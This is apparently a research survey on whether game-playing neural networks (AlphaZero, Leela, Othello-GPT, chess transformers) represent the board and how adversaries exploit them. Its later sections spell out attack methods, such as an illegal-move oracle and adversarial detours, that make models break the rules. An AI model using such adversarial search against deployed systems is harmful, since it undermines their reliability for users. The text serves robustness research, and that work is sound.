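Search helps less with fortresses, positions where one side has far more material but can't break through the other's defences. The mathematician Roger Penrose drew attention to an example in which White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of interlocking pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another indefinitely. White can still lose by moving a pawn, for example to capture a trapped rook, because this opens the wall.

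A person can see that nothing will change and stop calculating. An engine that counts material scores the position as an overwhelming advantage for Black, and searching a few more moves only produces more positions with the same score. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is very far ahead to search.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar positions, and on a smaller set of puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. A quickly trained version, using a million search visits per position, evaluated under 4% of the fortress set correctly and solved about 12% of the puzzles. In Penrose's position, its value network predicted a win for White, and its search then predicted a loss.

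To find out why, the researchers let AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from the test positions, without giving it the solutions. Its score rose to 96% on the fortress set and 76% on the puzzles. Penrose has argued that human understanding isn't wholly algorithmic, and some people hoped such positions would reveal what machines lack. This experiment counts against that hope, because AlphaZero learned to handle most of them through ordinary trial and error.

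AlphaZero could apply what it learned to similar positions but not to very different ones. When the researchers trained it on a random part of the fortress set, it judged 88% of the rest correctly. When they trained it on one Penrose position and its relatives and tested it on another, its accuracy was only 12%. KataGo's developers saw much the same pattern with different kinds of ring.

The remaining errors came mostly from too little exploration. In a long puzzle, one wrong move spoils the solution, so AlphaZero rarely followed the right sequence to a successful result. Starting games from the middle of the puzzles and choosing moves more randomly raised its puzzle score to 94%. Altering the counter for the 50-move rule raised its score on the fortress set to 100%.

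### A team of different players

Training on the test positions works only if someone has already found them. Zahavy and colleagues therefore tried to make AlphaZero better at positions it had not trained on, by training a team of up to ten players that play differently. The players share one network, which receives an extra input specifying which of them is playing. One player is rewarded only for winning. The others are also rewarded for keeping their pieces on different squares from those of their most similar teammate.

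The players developed different pawn structures and preferred different openings. Each player searches a puzzle separately, and a rule then selects one player's answer, mainly by how highly that player rates its best move. Some of the players solved two well-known Penrose positions without training on them, which the original AlphaZero couldn't do.

The gains depended heavily on the type of test. With full training and 100 million visits, selecting among the players solved 9 percentage points more of a set of 200 hard puzzles than the team's main player alone. It made no clear difference on the fortresses or the multi-move puzzles. Variety helps produce solutions, but the selection rule often failed to choose a player that had the right answer.

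In ordinary games, the team was 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero. About 30 of those points came from the main player alone, and the rest came from choosing the player with the best earlier results in each opening. Nobody tested the team against a trained adversary, so the result doesn't show that it would be harder to exploit.

### A wrong evaluation is not a lost game

Many of these mistakes would not change the result of a game. In one position from the fortress set, AlphaZero's value network wrongly predicts a win, but White has only two legal moves and both draw. Similarly, an engine that already faces a fortress can't win even if it evaluates the position correctly. The error matters earlier, if the engine exchanges pieces and gives up a real win for a fortress, or later, if it takes risks trying to win a drawn position.

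People have exploited this second kind of error. Zahavy and colleagues describe how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in 2008. He closed the position, offered sacrifices and let the engine overreach trying to win. This was adversarial play because it relied on a known weakness of computers. Such wins have become rarer as engines have improved.

It is unclear how the engines of 2026 would score on the older tests. Fluri and colleagues used versions from around 2022. Zahavy and colleagues report that the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses in 2021, and even the best network failed on some of them after a million visits. Sometimes the engine hadn't explored the right move enough, and sometimes it found the move but still misjudged the position. Crystal, a variant of Stockfish, includes code written to detect fortresses.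 Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but these are errors the networks make without search.

None of these studies trained an opponent to beat a full-strength engine from the normal starting position, the way Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. If the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable, as Gleave and colleagues argue, Leela should be a promising target. But their evidence comes entirely from Go, and a reader of their post asked how they knew the two exploits they cited were distinct.

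Leela's network would be easier to attack when it plays without search, but a successful attack would be weaker evidence of a blind spot. The network alone is about as strong as a very good human player, so an opponent could beat it just by playing better.

### Why chess may differ from Go

Chess engines are harder to exploit because games can end in a draw. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If so, an opponent who only draws gets no more than the minimax value, and the engine's exploitability could still be zero. An adversary that steers an engine into a fortress has therefore achieved much less than one that captures KataGo's ring. Still, a novice who could draw with Stockfish at will would have found a remarkable weakness.

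Search also corrects more of the important mistakes in chess than in Go. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, compared with a couple of hundred in Go, and a tactical blunder usually loses a piece or the king within a few moves. Most chess traps are therefore more like the gift attack on KataGo, which fails once the program searches a little deeper, than the ring attack, which can delay the decisive capture. For any position with up to seven pieces, engines can also look up the exact result in a tablebase.

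Zahavy and colleagues give an example of how much search depth matters. In the 2004 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik prepared an opening with an engine that initially evaluated it as winning for him. His opponent, Peter Leko, let his own engine calculate for longer, found that his attack would succeed, and won the game. Modern engines solve the position easily.

It is also harder to recover from bad play in chess than in Go. The adversary that beats KataGo can give away most of the board because capturing one huge group is worth more than everything it has lost. Checkmate can also overcome any disadvantage, but it takes pieces to deliver, and an engine far ahead in material can usually win before a slow plan works.

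A less convincing reason is that chess may be transitive, with no loops like the one in Go, where a novice beats the adversary that beats KataGo. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this to explain why elaborate methods of choosing training opponents did no better than simple ones. But their players were all trying to play good chess, whereas the ring adversary had specialised in beating one opponent.

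Draws and search are the better explanations, but nobody seems to have tested them by training an adversary against a chess engine for as long as the ring attack required. An attack on Leela would probably have the best chance in closed positions, where locked pawns can delay the consequences of a mistake by dozens of moves.

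## Do transformers trained only on game moves keep track of the board?

Unlike KataGo and Leela, a transformer trained only on lists of moves has to infer everything about the board, even which squares are next to each other. If it predicts legal moves, it is either exploiting patterns in the lists or working out the position. Experiments on Othello and chess give good evidence that these transformers work out the position, at least in ordinary games.

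### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Discs never leave the board, so a game lasts at most 60 moves, but a disc can change colour many times. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but not the colour of the disc on each square.

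In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between strong human players.

The researchers then checked whether the network's top-ranked move was legal at every point in games that were not in its training data. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on human games, and 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers trained the network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

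Researchers looked for a board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the network. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that probes this complex might be computing the board themselves. The poor result on the untrained network counts against this, but Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the network's activations. They picked one disc in a position and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise use information about earlier moves to restore the disc's original colour.

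If the network uses this board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board. The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 before the intervention to 0.12 afterwards.

The intervention worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, though each test changed only one square. The network could not have memorised the legal moves for those boards, so it must have learned something more general about how discs make moves legal.

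### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained them to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

These labels suit the network because it predicts moves for both players and the same rule applies to each. Suppose its activations encode each disc as a number m, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is then black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can read m, but it can't multiply m by t because it only adds up weighted activations. A probe with an extra layer can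 approximate the product.

The 75% is also about what a probe would score if it could detect empty squares but not disc colours. On average, about 53% of squares are empty during a game, so a probe that detected all of them and picked each disc's colour at random would score about 76%.

The new result largely removes the worry about complex probes and makes interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's representation of a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

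The model's representation of the board also has some internal structure. Linear probes for Othello use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) recovered these directions from one vector for each square, one vector for each label and a rule for combining the two. Their interventions could change several squares at once with almost no errors, although they tried many intervention strengths for every test case, which makes success easier.

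The result also doesn't depend on the exact rules of Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar networks on variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs disappear. Linear probes could read the board from the network's activations in each variant. When a network had learned two variants, probes trained on the first could be used to change its representation of the board in the second almost as effectively as probes trained on the second.

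### A board that the network doesn't use

At least one version of Othello-GPT seems to encode the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions, some with only one layer. Even the smallest chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read about 90% of squares from a one-layer network. But when the researchers altered the encoded board, that network's predictions did not change accordingly, although a four-layer version did respond to such changes.

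In the full eight-layer network, Hazineh and colleagues found that changing one layer at a time worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Probes are close to their most accurate in the last two layers, but changes there had no effect, apparently because the network has already used the board information by then.

The network may also rely on the board less as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had identified all the legal moves. If the network needs the board to find the moves, the board should come first. But from about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

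Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler cue may be enough to predict them, such as whether a square is empty and next to certain discs. The probes also become less accurate at this stage. But interventions at every layer still worked after move 30, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses its representation of the board, apparently together with shortcuts.

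### A chess model that also estimates skill

The clearest results came from networks trained on random games. The same methods had worked poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games, which left open whether networks form an internal board only when their training data are artificial. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games. He trained transformers to predict the text of 16 million human chess games from the server Lichess, one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation.

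Karvonen's larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, which he rates at about 1300. By the tenth turn, every game in a sample of 100 had reached a sequence of moves that did not appear in the training data. Linear probes correctly identified which of 13 possible contents each square held for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on an untrained network.

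To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen deleted a piece the network was about to move from its activations, without changing the list of moves. Before the deletion, only about 41% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it kept moving that piece. After the deletion, 92% were legal.

This result is weaker than the Othello result, since 8% of moves were still illegal. Deleting a pawn also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct, so the vector for "my pawn on this square" affects other pawns too.

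The network had also learned something about the players' skill. A linear probe could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. This information helps predict the next move because weak players make different moves from strong ones.

Karvonen then took the average difference between activations in strong and weak players' games, and added it to the network's activations while it played. From the normal starting position, its win rate against Stockfish rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference reduced the win rate to 11.9%. Adding the difference helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

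One likely explanation is that random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. It is trained to continue a game plausibly, and a bad move can be the most plausible continuation. Some of its poor moves may therefore reflect a correct inference about the players' skill rather than an error about the board. An opponent might be able to make the network play worse by making odd moves early in a game, although Karvonen didn't test this.

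### Seven language models and a criticism of probes

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) argues that probes are weak evidence of a world model, partly because their results can reflect accidental correlations and partly because a separate probe for each square doesn't show how the network arranges the board as a whole. Yuan and Søgaard therefore trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and compared the models' activations directly.

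When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made results worse. Error rates were much higher when the models had to produce two moves in a row, at 2.8% to 6.2% after training on random games and 21.9% to 37.2% after training on human games. A single-move test can therefore overstate a model's grasp of the game.

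Yuan and Søgaard compared models by looking for a linear transformation that would align one model's activations with another's on the same games. The similarity scores ranged from about 70% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence that the models represent the board internally than the earlier studies had provided.

That conclusion is doubtful. Two models can have similar activations because they use the same shortcuts, or because both keep track of the move number. The models in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that little training chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. High similarity between models that make so many illegal moves can't be a good measure of whether they represent the board correctly.

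The criticism of probes is fair, but it applies less to the earlier studies, because those also used interventions. An accidental correlation might let a probe read the board from a model's activations, but editing those activations would then be unlikely to produce the right new set of legal moves. The results on seven models show that learning to predict legal Othello moves doesn't depend on one design.

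### A bag of heuristics

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't work out a position by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because it would need one layer per move and has only eight. One hypothesis is that it instead uses a "bag of heuristics," meaning many small rules that are each usually right and whose effects add up.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one such rule to a single neuron in the second layer. Rows have letters and columns have numbers, so A4 is on the top edge and B4, C4 and D4 run down from it towards the centre. Under the rule, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule doesn't need to check D4 because it is one of the four squares occupied from the start.

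Suppose Black has just played A4 and White is about to move. For the network, "mine" now means white and "theirs" means black.

| Column before the move | Discs that A4 traps | Correct answer | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 white, D4 black | B4 and C4 | All three are "theirs" | Right |
| B4 to E4 white, F4 empty | Only discs along the top row | All three are "mine" | Wrong |
| B4 empty | Only discs along the top row | B4 is empty | None, because the neuron stays inactive |

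In the first case, Black's discs on A4 and D4 trap the two white discs between them, so those two turn black. In the second, no black disc closes the line, so the column stays white. This difference doesn't affect the rule, which depends only on which squares are occupied, and the network can get that directly from the list of moves.

The rule was right about B4 and C4 in 37 of 50 test games. In six others, one of those squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two squares was still "mine" and the neuron pushed the network's representation of the board in the wrong direction. The network then took longer to reach the right answer, but did so by the fifth layer in all seven games.

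No single rule explains much of how the network tracks the board. In the position where researchers first found this rule, it accounted for 20% to 25% of the change in how the network classified C4 between the first two layers. The neuron affects only a few squares, so the network needs other rules for other parts of the board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. They trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, for each neuron to predict its activity. In one layer that helps choose moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

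The rules in this layer typically describe a pattern that makes a move legal. For example, a player can play at C0 if C0 is empty, the next square on the diagonal (D1) is "theirs", and the one after that (E2) is "mine". The new disc would trap the opponent's disc on D1.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the network relied on these neurons by switching off the ones for a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, a move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but in most cases the move kept much more of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

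About half the neurons in that layer don't fit a short rule. Some may follow longer rules than the trees could express, and others may contribute to calculations spread over many neurons. The evidence therefore suggests that local rules play a large role, but it doesn't show that the network contains nothing else.

If the hypothesis is right, a network like Othello-GPT could fail in a position where several rules are wrong at once and later layers don't correct them, though none of these studies looked for such a position. Wu's explanation of KataGo's errors about rings similarly involves a method that works on nearly every board but breaks down on a rare shape.

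### What the averages leave open

These experiments show that the networks encode a board and that, in the larger networks, predictions depend on it in ordinary games. But nearly all the figures are averages over random samples. The 3.8 million games that Li and colleagues set aside for testing contain well over 200 million positions, so even at an error rate of 0.01%, the network would choose an illegal move in more than 20,000 of them.

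The figure also covers only the network's first choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, such as playing on an occupied square or trapping none of the opponent's discs. Averaged over 1,000 games, this probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Choosing moves at random according to the network's probabilities would therefore break the rules much more often than always playing its top choice. The rise fits the earlier finding that the encoded board becomes less accurate late in the game.

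Cao and colleagues argue that reading the board from a network reveals little about whether it has learned how the board changes. Interventions partly answer this, since they show that the network can derive legal moves from an altered board. But researchers made those changes themselves, usually to one square of a randomly chosen position. They didn't search for sequences of legal moves that would lead the network to encode the wrong board, or to choose an illegal move from the right one. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined chess models under attack and found only a weak causal link between the board that probes read and the moves the models predicted.

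## Can an adversary make such a transformer break the rules?

A transformer can choose a legal next step almost every time even if its world model is badly wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* using taxi routes in Manhattan, where the map a model implies can be compared with the real one. Researchers later searched for legal chess moves that lead a model to reply with an illegal one.

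### Good directions from an impossible map

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top choices were legal turns, and 96% to 99% of the complete routes they gave between new pairs of points were valid. A linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations with 91% to 99% accuracy.

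The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real streets wherever a route followed them and added a new one only when the model took a turn that didn't exist. The resulting map included streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

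Detours caused the models to fail. The researchers replaced some of a model's directions with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With 1% of directions replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model did much better, and 74% of its routes were still valid with three-quarters of its directions replaced. That figure fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal turn that the model rated least likely.

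### Tests of whole sequences

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why next-step accuracy can miss such problems. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

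The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, suggests a better test. Two states differ only if some sequence of steps is legal from one and illegal from the other, and that sequence may be long. The researchers therefore compared longer continuations in two ways:

- **Compression.** If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
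- **Distinction.** If two routes lead to different states, the model should accept some continuations after one and not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes.

The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The researchers also applied the tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT.

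| Training data | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The compression test is strict because one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The random-walk model would have scored 100% if the researchers had looked only one step ahead.

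The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passes these tests almost perfectly. Even when the researchers replaced half its moves with the legal moves it rated least likely, it made no illegal moves in 97% of games. The version trained on championship games made an illegal move in about a third of games when they replaced 1% of its moves. This fits the earlier finding that interventions worked well only on the version trained on random games.

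The poor results for Manhattan are partly due to too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a standard transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Its compression score was 65%, and it gave valid routes 85% of the time with three-quarters of its directions replaced. They argue that training does little to make transformers summarise the current state, because they can look back at the whole sequence at every step. When they also trained a model to predict its own next internal state, its compression score rose to 71% and its share of valid routes to 95%. The compression score is a poor guide to robustness, though, because another model scored only 32% on compression and still gave valid routes 87% of the time.

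### What a model learns from a few examples

A different test examines a model's inductive bias, which is how it extrapolates when it learns a new task from little data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models further on a few labelled move lists. A model that extrapolates from the board should give the same label to two move lists that produce the same board, and often different labels to lists that produce different boards.

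On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not given the network a bias towards relying on the board.

The models seem instead to group boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained Mamba networks, another type of model, to output the whole board, the boards often had discs of the wrong colour but exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had recovered enough of the board to choose the next move. This is compatible with the high accuracy of probes on Othello-GPT, because a network can encode information without relying on it to learn something new.

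Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits in ten million solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

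*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to the way the model received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the model had to learn which positions were near each other, and it learned this poorly. A transformer that received ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training, learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When Liu and colleagues also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. So transformers can learn the law, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that they have.

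### Searching for an illegal reply

Replacing moves at random may miss rare mistakes, so a stricter test has to look for them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity did this for chess. Let W(s) be the set of legal continuations after a legal sequence of moves s, and let m(s) be the move that the model chooses. In this notation, soundness means that

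m(s) is in W(s) for every legal sequence s after which at least one legal move exists.

A model can be sound even if it never plays some legal moves, but a single illegal move proves it unsound. Earlier theoretical work shows that a model cannot, in general, learn the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone, but it can achieve soundness under reasonable assumptions.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 12 layers each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, two million and ten million random legal games, respectively. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games that Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game was longer than 150 moves, counting both players' moves.

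The standard objective was to predict the next symbol in the game. The distribution objective trained the model to give equal probability to every legal option. This should teach the rules more directly, because a model trained on good games can't easily learn to distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones. The other two objectives each added a joint probe to one of these, an extra output that learned to predict the board state while the model learned to predict moves.

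In each test the adversary played White and the model played Black, always choosing its most probable reply. The adversary could make only legal moves. It succeeded if the model replied with an illegal move or declared the game over when it wasn't. Each model played from 1,000 openings of ten moves taken from its own training data, against three attacks and two baselines:

- **Illegal-move oracle.** For each legal move, this attack checks how much probability the model would give to its likeliest illegal reply. It plays the move for which that probability is highest.
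- **Board-state oracle.** This attack plays the legal move after which a probe misreads the board most badly.
- **Adversarial detours.** This attack, taken from the Manhattan study, plays the legal move that the model itself rates least likely.
- **Random moves.** This baseline plays any legal move.
- **The model's own moves.** This baseline plays the legal move that the model rates most likely for White, so it is a cooperative opponent.

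None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one attack succeeded almost every time. The table gives success rates against two models trained with the standard objective.

| Opponent | Ten million random games | 16 million human games | 16 million human games, starting after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97% | About 38% | 86% |
| Board-state oracle | 54% | About 6% | 25% |
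| Adversarial detours | 52% | About 7% | 37% |
| Random moves | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The model's own moves | 17% | 29% | 35% |

Othello-GPT's good result under adversarial detours is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems. Detours did no better than random moves in either of the first two columns, and nobody has reported testing Othello-GPT against the illegal-move oracle.

### From rare errors to near-certain failure

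The models trained on the large datasets looked reliable on ordinary test games, where 99.75% to 99.98% of their moves were legal. If a model makes an illegal reply with probability q each time, independently of its other replies, the chance of at least one in n replies is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A game of 150 moves contains 75 replies. At the lower rate of legal moves, q is 0.0025 and the model would fail in about 17% of games. At the higher rate, q is 0.0002 and it would fail in about 1.5%.

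The model trained on ten million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would fail in about 10% of games. It failed in 17% of games against an opponent that played the model's own preferred moves, so independence is a tolerable approximation when the opponent isn't looking for mistakes. Against the illegal-move oracle, it failed in 97% of games.

The attack also works quickly. Games against this model lasted 51.5 moves on average after the opening, so the model made about 26 replies per game. At its ordinary error rate, it would fail in less than 4% of games that short. Under attack, its error rate works out to about 3.8% per reply, 27 times the ordinary rate.

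Much of this increase could come from having a choice of moves. White typically has around 30 legal moves. If the model would respond illegally in one position in 700, the chance that at least one of 30 moves leads to such a position is about 4%, close to the observed rate. This is only a rough guide, because errors aren't spread evenly over positions, and the same calculation greatly overestimates how quickly the attack beats the models trained on small datasets. But it shows that an adversary can succeed by recognising a rare error one move ahead and choosing the move that leads to it, without steering the game into strange positions that the model can't handle at all.

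The attack needs no training and takes about half a minute per game on one H100, a recent data-centre processor. The ring attack on KataGo took thousands of GPU-days to train. However, this attacker needs to see the model's probabilities, and its goal is much easier than beating KataGo, since one illegal move by the model anywhere in the game is enough.

About half of the attack's successes against this model were false game endings, in which the model declared an unfinished game over. The model can't simply have copied these from games in which a player resigned, because every random game in the training data ended by the rules. A false ending breaks the rules, but it is a less striking failure than an illegal move. If only illegal moves are counted, the attack still succeeded in 44.5% of games, a rate of about 1.7% per reply.

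The attack still works when the model doesn't always choose its most probable reply. It succeeded in 96% of games when Balogh and Jelasity had the model pick randomly among its four most probable symbols at each step. They take this as evidence that the attack finds both isolated errors and regions where the model's knowledge is poor. They also trained another 24 models with the LLaMA design, and the attack succeeded in 98% of games against the one that corresponds to this model.

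### The human-game model after random moves

The model trained on human games seemed much safer, since the strongest attack succeeded in only about 38% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this was because the model learned to predict good moves. It concentrates its probability on a few sensible options, which tend to keep the game close to its training data.

To test this, they started games after random legal moves by both sides. The attack's success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. After 60 random moves, even an opponent that kept playing at random caused a failure in half the games. The model had therefore not learned rules that hold in every legal position.

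However, an adversary might not be able to reach these positions, because half of the 60 moves were random moves for the model's own side, which it would probably never have chosen. The 86% is good evidence about soundness, which concerns every legal sequence, but it overstates how often an adversary could succeed from a normal opening. The 38% is only a lower bound on that rate. A variant of the attack that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies succeeded in 48% of games from normal openings, and the original attack succeeded in 66% against the LLaMA counterpart. An adversary that looked more than one move ahead might do better.

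### Why the distribution objective looks worse

The paper's main results seem to contradict its claim that the distribution objective is a better way to learn the rules. For models trained on ten million random games, the objective raised the success rate of the illegal-move oracle from 97.2% to 99.2% and of random moves from 67% to 87%. For models trained on human games, it raised the success rate of random moves from 11% to 91%.

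Much of the difference comes from when the models fail. Many models, especially those trained with this objective on large datasets, become extremely unreliable after move 150, the limit in the training data. The success rate counts a failure at move 151 the same as one at move 20. Against the illegal-move oracle, the model trained on ten million random games lasted an average of 81 moves with the distribution objective and 51.5 with the standard one.

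The distribution objective also makes long games more likely, because it teaches a model to treat all legal moves as equally good. Against random moves, games with the standard model trained on human games lasted 50 moves on average, probably because the model often won. With the distribution objective, they lasted 132 moves, so many must have reached the point where the model breaks down. Longer games are therefore not always a sign of resilience, although Balogh and Jelasity treat them as one.

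Some results are more favorable to the objective. On ordinary test games, it raised the human-game model's share of legal moves from 99.85% to 99.98%. With the variant that adds up all illegal replies, the success rate against the model trained on ten million random games fell slightly, from 99.4% to 96.7%. But the objective didn't help against every attack or with the smallest datasets. The LLaMA models also failed mostly before move 150, so game length can't explain all the failures. The objective seems to improve a model's knowledge of the rules in games of familiar length, but not enough to make the model sound.

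Balogh and Jelasity also take the breakdown after move 150 as a sign that the models lack a representation of the board that is independent of game length, but the breakdown may have another cause. Their main models receive a learned signal for each position in the sequence, and those beyond the training limit are untrained. These untrained signals could disrupt a model even if it had represented the board well up to that point. The LLaMA models encode sequence position differently, and some of them can still choose legal moves after move 150.

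### Does the encoded board determine the moves?

Three findings led Balogh and Jelasity to conclude that the board read by probes has no causal role in most of their models' predictions.

First, training a model to report the board barely improved its play. For the standard model trained on ten million random games, the joint probe was essentially 100% accurate, compared with 95.5% for a probe trained afterwards. The illegal-move oracle still succeeded in 97.6% of games, slightly more than before. Against the human-game model, the oracle's success rate fell only from about 38% to about 35%.

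Second, the researchers compared two gradients, one for errors in the predicted move and one for errors in the probe's board. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase that error. The two were nearly perpendicular in all 24 models, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1, where 1 means exactly perpendicular. Changing the activations to correct the board would therefore have had almost no immediate effect on the predicted move.

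Third, the probe often decoded the board correctly when the model's move was illegal. The board-state oracle made the probes much less accurate but was a weak attack. When it succeeded against the standard model trained on ten million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. With a joint probe, this fell to 5%. (The paper's text describes these figures the other way round, but the table's caption fits the paper's conclusion.) Errors in the model's board state, at least as the probe decodes it, therefore can't explain most of these illegal moves.

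These findings seem to conflict with the earlier interventions on Othello and chess models, in which editing the encoded board changed the moves, but the experiments differ in several ways.

The most important difference is that Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where a model may already have finished using it. If the middle layers use the board to choose a move, the last layer can hold the board and the chosen move in separate directions, and the gradients will be orthogonal even though the board determined the move. This would match Hazineh and colleagues' finding that edits to Othello-GPT worked in the middle layers but not in the last two. In Karvonen's chess models, probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model, and his edits changed the moves.

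Which layer matters also varies between models. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained on board tasks by reinforcement learning. Copying in activations from a paired board at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose that board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, so a negative result at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

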